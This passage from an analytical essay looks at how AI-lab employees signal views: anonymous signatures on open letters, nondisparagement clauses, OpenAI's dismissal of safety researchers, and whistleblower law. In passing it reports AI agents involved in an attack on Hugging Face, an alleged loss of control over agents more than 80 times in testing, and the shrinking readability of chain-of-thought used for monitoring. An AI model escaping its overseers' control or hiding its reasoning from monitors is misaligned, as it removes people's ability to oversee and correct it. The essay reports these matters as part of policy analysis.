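| Anthropic | 533 | 405 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 272 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 124 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 51 | 11 | 18% |
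| Others | 18 | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 867 | 267 | 24% |

Google's share is about twice OpenAI's. The 17-point gap is too large to put down to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points in groups of this size. The 6-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is only just larger than chance would explain, and Meta's figure is based on 11 people.

The number of signatures grew after the first day. The letter's own site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), soon showed 1,171, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290, and the blogger Willison gave 1,324 in early August. The anonymous share fell to 20% if all 190 later signers gave their names, or rose to 35% if none did.

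The list is limited as evidence about AI safety researchers. Its signers include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer, and the anonymous entries give an employer but no job title, so readers can't tell whether safety researchers hid their names more often than salespeople did. A few of the "named" signers gave only a first name, and one used the pen name Roon.

The anonymous signatures are probably confidential, meaning that the organizers know who signed, because they would need to know this to keep out pranksters. The list doesn't show how they checked that anonymous signers worked at the companies given. Mistral, Imbue and humans& each have one anonymous signer. At a small company, colleagues may be able to guess who it was.

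### What signers added in their own words

Signers could also leave a public comment, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. About 7% of the named signers commented, compared with 2% of the anonymous ones, who left five comments in total.

One would expect the opposite if anonymous signers had a lot to say and were only waiting for a safe place to say it. But style or detail can give away a comment's author, and many of the named comments carry weight because of the author's job. The head of pretraining at Anthropic wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, which he couldn't have said anonymously without revealing who he was.

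The anonymous commenters weren't more alarmed than the named ones, either. One anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that society was unprepared, but a Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security abilities of the newest models and worried mainly about hospitals and other poorly protected targets. None of the five anonymous commenters criticized their own employer, but a Google employee wrote under his own name that he feared his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. An Anthropic manager, also named, called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

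The comments also show how little a signature reveals about someone's beliefs, since people with different views signed the same text. One OpenAI signer was afraid of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An Anthropic signer didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. A Google researcher who signed thought trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

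In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praises the letter for asking only for preparation, avoiding words such as "pause" and not spelling out the full danger, so that people with quite different views of the risk could sign. An anonymous signer was therefore hiding a fairly mild opinion. A letter that put the chance of extinction at 20% would have attracted fewer signers, and a larger share of them might have wanted to stay anonymous.

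Some people also sign because of the effect they expect a statement to have. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Signing for this reason is not insincere, but it makes the signature partly a political act. People may sign a text they find slightly too strong or too weak because they want it to have many signatures.

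### Was it cheap to sign?

Skeptics can reasonably say that signing took no courage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both posted messages of support. An engineer who signed with her chief executive's support hasn't shown that she would publicly disagree with him.

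At Anthropic, the pressure may even have worked the other way. An employee who was unsure about the statement might have signed by name because her colleagues and the chief executive had, so the 405 named signatures could overstate support a little. The 128 anonymous ones are better evidence of sincere agreement because nobody can please a manager by signing anonymously, though those signers may still have wanted to raise the total.

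If signing carried little risk, though, it is odd that a quarter of Anthropic's signers withheld their names. One explanation is that the companies posted their support after the letter was public, so people who signed earlier may not have known what position their employer would take. Company leaders can also change their position after an employee's name is permanently public. And an employee may trust the chief executive but not her own manager, who is under pressure to launch a product.

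Google, which has the highest anonymous share, was also the least supportive of the three largest employers on the list. Its only comment in Metz and Ghaffary's report on the letter, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, was a general sentence about its commitment to developing AI safely. That fits the idea that people hide their names when they are unsure of their employer's support. But a chief strategy officer and a vice president at Google's AI division had signed, so staff had some protection. The idea doesn't fit the other companies well, because Anthropic had been calling for an option to slow down since June, yet its staff signed anonymously somewhat more often than OpenAI's.

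### Reasons other than fear of an employer

People have many reasons to keep their names off a list that anyone can search. They may want to avoid online abuse or calls from reporters and recruiters. They may plan to work for someone who opposes regulation. Some dislike publicity.

They may also worry about the government, since the letter was a petition to it. Fortune (2026) described US policy at the time as chaotic, with the Trump administration restricting some advanced models and releasing others under few clear rules. One named signer from Anthropic mentioned that he was a foreign national. An employee on a work visa might support the petition but not want officials to see her name on it, even if her employer didn't mind.

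Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to stay anonymous. A general wish for privacy probably doesn't explain the gap, because there is no obvious reason for that wish to be stronger at Google. Google's staff may be more afraid of management, or different kinds of people may have signed at each company. Google's signers include engineers in its cloud business and others who don't usually discuss AI policy, while many OpenAI researchers already have a public profile and lose less by adding their names.

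Anonymity could also have been more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI because a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed the letter. The first people to sign a petition are usually the most committed and tend to be happy to give their names. Later signers are likely to be less comfortable with publicity. An employer with many signers could therefore have a higher proportion of anonymous ones than an employer with few, even if its staff were no more afraid.

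The organizers of the next letter could add an optional question to the form for anonymous signers, asking why they are not giving their names. The options might be the employer, online abuse, the government, general privacy and other reasons. The organizers could publish the counts for any company with, say, 50 or more anonymous signers, which in July would have covered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The answers would depend on how far signers trusted the organizers, but someone who trusted them enough to sign would probably trust them with the reason.

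### The people who didn't sign

The anonymous share leaves out everyone who agreed with a letter and didn't dare to sign it even anonymously. This makes it a poor measure of fear when fear is strong. Suppose 100 employees of a company support a letter, and consider what they might do at three levels of risk:

| Risk of signing | Sign by name | Sign anonymously | Don't sign | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
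| Low | 70 | 20 | 10 | 22% |
| Moderate | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Severe | 12 | 8 | 80 | 40% |

As the risk grows, some people who would have given their names sign anonymously, which raises the anonymous share of signatures. Others who would have signed anonymously don't sign at all, which lowers it. In the severe case, the few who still sign include people who have already decided to leave and don't mind being named. The anonymous share is lower than in the moderate case, although many more people are hiding their views.

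A low anonymous share at OpenAI or Meta could mean that staff felt safe, or that nervous staff didn't sign. Comparing signatures with company size doesn't show which. OpenAI, Anthropic and all of Google supplied 1,054 signatures on the first day, so at least nine in ten of the more than 11,000 employees in Glass.ai's count probably hadn't signed, but most of them may never have seen the letter or may have been too busy to care.

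Others will have disagreed with the letter, but they can't sign against it. An Anthropic engineer who thinks the fears are overblown may also be reluctant to criticize a text her chief executive has signed. An open letter can therefore reveal hidden worry but not hidden optimism. To learn about both, a company would have to hold an anonymous vote with a "no" option.

### A Right to Warn, 2024

An older letter shows what people do when signing means accusing their own industry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, or 46%, were anonymous, as The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles,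 which Engadget summarized and which the letter itself, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out in more detail:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with money an employee has already earned.
2. They would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.
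3. They would support a culture of open criticism.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who voice concerns about safety.

The first principle was a response to practices such as OpenAI's exit agreements, which reporters had exposed a few weeks earlier. The second would require more than confidentiality, because employees can't verify a promise from the company's own legal department.

Unlike the July 2026 letter, this one includes a reason for anonymity. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and pointed to earlier cases in the industry. This is direct testimony about motive, but anonymous signatures also strengthen a request for protection from retaliation, so a signer who was only slightly nervous had an extra reason to withhold her name.

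Thirteen people are also too few for a reliable percentage. One different choice would have changed the share by 8 points. If these signers had been only as likely to choose anonymity as those who signed in July 2026, six or more of the 13 would still have done so about 6% of the time. The difference between 46% and 24% is therefore probably real. The 2024 signers also included former employees, who can't lose their jobs but may have had shares at stake.

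### We Will Not Be Divided, 2026

A letter from early 2026 would be a better comparison, because many people signed it against their employers' interests. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon over similar terms. Employees of both companies published "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse as well.

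The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". To counter this, they published how many people agreed.

The number of signers grew within days. An early count in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gives 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Fanpage.it's *L'IA non deve uccidere* counts 350 and 65. By March 4 the total was 957, according to the South Korean reporter 김 (2026) in *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*. Many people may have been willing to sign once enough others had, like the ten engineers in the earlier example who each wait for colleagues to speak first. The growth may also have come from news of the letter spreading.

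The organizers verified signatures and let signers remain anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that signers, who included former employees, had to prove that they held a Google or OpenAI email address. This keeps outsiders off the list, but it may weaken the protection that anonymity gives signers from their employers. If the organizers check an address by emailing it, the employer's mail system has a record of the message, which could let the employer identify signers who are anonymous to the public.

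Neither Fanpage.it nor 김 separates named from anonymous signers, so the counts can't show whether people hid their names more often on this letter than on the one in July. They do show that Google employees were not especially timid. By the time of Fanpage.it's count, 350 had signed this letter opposing what their company was negotiating, compared with 191 on the first day of a petition that senior people at Google supported. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote separately to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position and so was more likely than the company's negotiators to be receptive.

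### Does the anonymous share rise with the risk?

| Letter | Who would be annoyed | Signatures | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | The signers' current or former employers | 13 | 46% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon | 957 by March 4 | No split in the press counts |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Few people at Anthropic or OpenAI, less clear at Google | 1,134 on the first day | 24% |

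Of the two letters whose share of anonymous signers is known, the one that criticized the signers' employers had the higher share, as expected. But two letters would fall in that order by chance half the time, and these two differ in much more than risk. Two years passed between them, the AI companies grew, and the subject became respectable. The 2024 signers were a small circle who had written a complaint together, while in 2026 more than a thousand people put their names to a text that others had circulated. Even a third share in the expected order would be weak evidence, since three letters would line up by chance one time in six.

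The consequences signers expected also matter more than those that followed. Sofia Liguori signed the July letter under her own name as a research engineer at Google, and resigned in October in protest at the company's military contracts (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, also signed by name, as did Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI later fired. The list can't show whether signing contributed to those dismissals, but anyone who hears about them may be less willing to sign the next letter by name, even if it is as mild as the last.

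The most useful missing number is the share of Google's signers on the military letter who were anonymous. Comparing it with the 35% who were anonymous in July would hold the company constant, and so remove most of the differences in how private employees are. A share of 60% in March would be good evidence that Google employees hide their names when they oppose their employer. A share near 35% would suggest that about a third of those willing to sign open letters prefer not to be named, whatever the subject.

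## Nondisparagement agreements, confidentiality rules and dismissals

AI companies limit what their researchers may say through contracts and internal rules on handling information, and they can dismiss people who break either. Some of the staff who leave their names off open letters probably have these limits in mind. OpenAI has dismissed at least five researchers who had worked on safety, two in April 2024 and three in October 2026, and both times it accused them of leaking or mishandling information.

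### What the documents forbid

A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing a company's private information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public facts. Suppose a researcher resigns because she thinks her company is moving too fast. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can tell a newspaper that the company is reckless, as long as she reveals no confidential information. She can't do that if she has also signed a nondisparagement agreement that still applies after she leaves.

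| Document | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing private information | Usually beyond the end of the job | Dismiss or sue |
| Nondisparagement agreement | Criticizing the company | During the job, for a set time afterward, or for life | Dismiss, sue or withhold money |
| Exit or severance agreement | Whatever the company adds when someone leaves, often criticism | From the day of leaving | Withhold severance pay or equity |
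| Internal rules on information | Using unapproved apps, sharing documents without permission | During the job | Dismiss |

Losing money is probably the strongest threat to someone who has left. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages over several years. At a fast-growing company, it can be worth more than everything else a person owns. A company that sues a critic draws more attention to the criticism, because it has to explain publicly in court why it objects. If the company controls her equity, it can withhold it instead, and she would have to sue to get it.

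A nondisparagement agreement can also forbid the signer to mention that it exists. If ten people leave a safety team and none of them criticizes the company, an outsider might conclude that all ten were content. If eight of them had promised not to criticize it, their silence would be weak evidence that they were content, but the outsider can't take this into account when the agreements are secret.

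### Equity for silence at OpenAI

OpenAI staff who criticized the company used to risk losing equity that had already vested, Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs* reports that in the spring of 2024 the company was also accused of threatening people who would not sign an agreement when they left.

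Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticize the company in future. He gave it up before anyone knew that OpenAI would cancel the terms. That is good evidence that he wanted to be free to speak, though it doesn't show that what he said later was accurate. Few people could afford to do the same. A colleague who shared his opinions but had a mortgage to pay might well have signed, and nobody outside the company would have learned what she thought.

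OpenAI says it canceled the terms in May 2024. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that summer that it had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees and updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Staff for Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, asked OpenAI twice in July for its past and present agreements and had not received them by the start of August. Still, any former employee could easily have exposed a false claim by producing a contract that OpenAI was still enforcing.

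In a June 2024 complaint that interested Senator Chuck Grassley, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They alleged that the agreements also required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC spokesperson would not confirm or deny that a complaint existed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Call for SEC Investigation*.

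If the allegation is accurate, the consent rule would have done more damage than the ban on criticism. An employee who has to ask her employer's permission before reporting it to a regulator reveals her identity to the employer, so the regulator can no longer protect her by keeping her name secret.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies whether any of their agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but not reports made internally or to regulators. It said it no longer had nondisparagement clauses except in mutual agreements with particular people, under which neither side may criticize the other. OpenAI didn't say how many of these agreements it had, so a former employee's silence is still hard to interpret, though much less so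 than before May 2024.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered the same question with a flat no. Its other answers show that staff can have good reason to keep quiet without a restrictive contract. It said that its whistleblowing policy wasn't public, protected only current employees and had no provision for anonymous reports. The human resources department ran the process and needed management's approval before it could investigate anything. OpenAI described a public policy with technical protection for anonymous reporters and investigators who could act without management's approval. Both companies were describing themselves, and a good written policy doesn't show how a manager will treat the person who uses it.

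### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Some contracts at Google DeepMind in London forbid staff to criticize Google for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about her clause on October 21, 2026. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he raised the problem with Google in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

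Current staff then read their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji of "1984", the title of George Orwell's novel. NDTV reports that two employees spoke to The Washington Post, which had reviewed a contract, only on condition of anonymity because they feared action by the company.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its nondisparagement clause against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires so that the clause would end when they left. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts.

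Existing Google staff therefore still have the old wording in their contracts, plus an executive's promise that a later executive could withdraw. A former employee who had relied on the promise might persuade a court to hold Google to it, but staff want an amended contract so that they wouldn't have to go to court.

The concession does little for surveys of current Google DeepMind staff. New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there, and the promise to existing staff applies only once they leave.

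The clause may have silenced fewer people before October 2026 than its wording suggests. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff signed it as a condition of getting the job. People who sign at the start have nothing yet to criticize, and few of them read every page. Those who only discovered the clause after Liguori's interview can't have held back because of it before then. The publicity may have made some of them more cautious for a while, until Google promised not to enforce it. At OpenAI, by contrast, people were given the agreement when they left, and by then they knew what they were agreeing not to say.

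One Google employee doubted that the company could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". It could intimidate people even if nobody at Google intended that. Before answering a reporter's questions, a researcher would have to guess how a British court would read her contract, or pay a lawyer to do so, but she could stay quiet without doing either.

### Two dismissals in 2024

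Nondisparagement agreements matter most after someone leaves, while current staff have more reason to worry about dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people. Izmailov had worked on the same team before moving to research on reasoning. It was unclear at the time what information they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later told his side on a podcast, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* introduced it as the details "at least according to Leopold".

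When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo appear not to have signed. There is no evidence that this played any part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. But when almost everyone signs a letter, anyone can see who didn't, so a careful employee might have signed despite disagreeing with it.

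The investigation that followed the failed removal of Altman found that his conduct did not require him to go. Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that staff had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. An employee with something damaging to report would have had to trust that her name would not reach Altman, who was chief executive again. If few people came forward, that would be weak evidence that few had something to report.

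### Three dismissals in 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been working on how much humans can see of what AI systems are doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehavior. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable. Some newer designs would let a model reason for longer while writing down less.

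In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs, and Balesni and Korbak were both in touch with him. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

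On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff called in the three, among others, and asked to see their phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Hindustan Times. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

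The three give these accounts of what they heard:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets |
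| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reasons for firing him only verbally, without details of what he had said or when. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

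OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

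Wiblin finds OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals weak, and suspicious because they differed from person to person although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. But an investigation of several people could easily find that each had broken a different rule, and a company that expected a public dispute would want to tell them all at once. The lack of anything in writing is more troubling, because the three can't rebut an unspecified charge. OpenAI may have an honest motive for vagueness too, since a detailed accusation would reveal part of the secret if it concerned the design of a model.

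All five researchers in the two rounds had worked on safety, but that doesn't show that OpenAI singles out safety researchers. Reporters are more likely to write about a safety researcher who loses her job than about a salesperson who does, so the known cases aren't a fair sample of people dismissed for leaking. Safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, because testing and review often involve other organizations, so they would break information rules more often even if they were no more careless. To tell whether OpenAI treats them differently, one would need to know how many people in every department it dismissed for leaking and how many it caught but kept.

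Balesni has left room for an innocent explanation, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation fits the public facts about as well as the other accounts do. A court case in which OpenAI had to produce its investigation file could show which account is right.

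### What the remaining staff may conclude

The employees who stayed at OpenAI don't know which account is right, and how candid they are depends on which one they believe. Wang worries that the fear the three described in their letter will keep employees from telling auditors what is going on, though no survey has measured it. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organizations.

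Even staff who believe their employer punishes careless handling of information, and not concern about safety, have reason to be more careful, because the two are hard to separate in this field. For example, one of the main safety questions about new systems is how much of a model's reasoning humans can read. That depends on the model's design, which is among a company's most valuable secrets. A researcher who wants to explain to an auditor why a new model frightens her may have to describe that design.

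Written rules on what staff may tell auditors would help, and Korbak has asked companies for them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get access similar to employees' to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told its own staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Anthropic employees can therefore tell in advance whether a conversation is allowed. But an employee who worries that a model's design is opaque still can't give METR the details of that design. Balesni and Korbak were pressing this kind of concern at OpenAI.

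OpenAI has said that it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations and is committed to placing outside assessors inside the company. It ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Redactions restrict the auditor and don't necessarily discourage staff from talking, but an employee who takes a risk to tell an auditor something can't be sure that the public will hear it.

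### Unlocked phones and promises of anonymity

The three researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and some of them had set their messages to disappear after a time. Anyone holding an unlocked phone can read the messages still on it and see that setting. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited it as one reason for dismissing them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal for work, but that using it was not the sole reason. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

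OpenAI was investigating a leak of its secrets, as a company is entitled to do, and nobody has claimed that it searched the phones for survey answers or interview notes. But a surveyor's promise of anonymity covers only the records the surveyor holds. A respondent's phone may contain the invitation, the survey's address in the browser history, a confirmation email and a calendar entry for the interview. If she signed up with an email alias, the phone's settings may list it.

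The AI Whistleblower Initiative advises employees to answer from a personal device, but that doesn't help someone who hands over the device when security asks for it. Refusing during a leak investigation looks like guilt, and so does a phone with its history wiped, as the disappearing messages showed.

Surveyors can reduce the traces a survey leaves by sending no confirmation messages, asking people to use a private browsing window, or asking the questions on paper or in person. They could also put the survey on a page that staff visit for other reasons, such as an industry newsletter. A record of the visit would then be weak evidence that someone took the survey, just as a "yes" is weak evidence in randomized response.

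Better survey design won't reassure people who no longer believe promises of anonymity. OpenAI's security staff questioned more people than the three the company dismissed, and the Journal's report made details of the search public. An employee who thinks her employer might one day read her phone will assume that an anonymous survey can still link her answers to her, and that at best the researchers will keep them confidential.

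### What the law protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that bars the worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety. Disclosures to the press or the public must meet more conditions than disclosures to the employer or an official regulator.

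Google's lifetime clause therefore can't stop a researcher in London from telling a regulator that the company hid a dangerous test result, even though the contract, according to Kirsch, makes no exception for this. It may still stop her from saying on a podcast that Google has lost its way, because that is an opinion and doesn't identify any of the listed kinds of failure. Much of what surveyors want to know from AI safety researchers is also opinion.

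In the United States, Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors, who report a security flaw that might let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need to reasonably believe what they reported. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker whose company retaliated could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill would not pay a reward for reporting.

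The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not passed when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it on November 5, 2026. Twenty-two groups had written in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, supporters will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by wide margins and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Grassley is a Republican, but Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz joined him in introducing the bill, which improves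 its chances.

The bill might have helped the fired researchers if it had been law in October. If a court had accepted Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring as a report of a specific danger, the dispute would have been over whether OpenAI fired him for those warnings or for his handling of information, and OpenAI would have had to show evidence. The bill would have done less to protect his conversations with METR, because an outside auditor, like a reporter or a survey researcher, is not Congress, the Justice Department or his boss.

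What counts as a violation also depends on other laws. California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for frontier AI. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace them with federal duties to publish information about models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If both bills passed, an employee who saw her company hide an incident could report a violation of federal law. Wiblin describes a draft that Anthropic circulated privately, which would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. If no federal duties replaced those requirements, the same employee would have fewer violations to report, and more of her concerns would count only as opinion.

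Regulators have reason to want such reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the company is withholding the details, as the state alleges, the state's best source would be the staff who saw what happened.

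Such protection could also encourage exaggeration. Under the bill, a worker who is fired after reporting a specific danger has a claim, while one who says only that the company is careless may not. An employee who expects to be fired anyway therefore has a reason to describe ordinary sloppiness as a danger to the public. The worker's belief must be reasonable, which limits this, but a court would apply that test long after her statement had reached Congress and the newspapers.

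### Whether a contract can reach a survey answer

Suppose a surveyor sends five questions to a researcher in London who has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a nondisparagement agreement like the one Kirsch posted. The answers in the table are based on a plain reading of the terms, and a court might read them differently.

| Question | Could an answer count as criticism of her employer? | Could it reveal private information? | Would British law protect the answer? |
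|---|---|---|---|
| What is your p(doom)? | Hardly | No | Probably not, but it needs little protection |
| How likely is your own company to cause a catastrophe? | Yes, if the figure is high | Perhaps, if it rests on internal tests | Doubtful, because a bare number contains little information |
| Does your company keep its published safety promises? | Yes, if she answers no | Perhaps | Only if she gives facts that show a listed failure |
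| Did your team skip a planned safety test last year? | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if skipping it broke a law or endangered people |
| Are your company's new models harder to monitor? | Perhaps | Yes | Doubtful, unless she can show a danger |

A p(doom) is about AI in general, and company leaders give theirs in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, so an Anthropic employee who answers 25% in a survey is giving the same estimate as her boss. An employee who answers 90% implies that her employer is doing something terrible, but she implies the same about its competitors, and a company that sued her over the number would look ridiculous.

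Employees' general statements about AI can still be used against their company. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term. The state uses the quote to argue that OpenAI's conduct is dangerous, though the employees were describing the technology. An employee who has seen this happen might soften even a general risk estimate, especially if the surveyor plans to publish averages by company. The headline "OpenAI staff put the risk at 40%" would damage the company even if no respondent had criticized it.

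Contracts probably distort answers most in the middle rows of the table. An employee with a gloomy view of AI can write down her p(doom) and then skip the question about her employer's promises. The survey results would then show staff who worry about AI but seem fairly satisfied with their company. That might be true, since people tend to join companies they trust, but the contracts would produce the same result if staff were dissatisfied.

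A company can't enforce a contract against a survey respondent it can't identify, so her decision to answer depends largely on how likely she thinks it is that her answer will be traced to her. Suppose she has $2 million in equity that the company could withhold, and she thinks there is a one in 200 chance that it will identify her and do so. Her expected loss is $10,000. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50, which would cover that risk only if the chance were below one in 40,000. People answer surveys for reasons other than money, but few of those reasons are worth $10,000, and she can skip a single question without losing anything.

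A survey could offer the answer "I am not free to say", separate from "prefer not to answer". Suppose 100 people answer a question about whether their company keeps its safety promises. Fifty say yes, 20 say no, and 30 say they aren't free to say. The share of critics is then between 20% and 50%, probably nearer the top, because a nondisparagement agreement doesn't stop a satisfied employee from saying yes. Some of the 30 may still be satisfied people who are worried about confidentiality. Anyone whose agreement is itself secret might break it by choosing that answer, so the surveyor would need to protect these replies as carefully as the critical ones.

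## What researchers said after leaving

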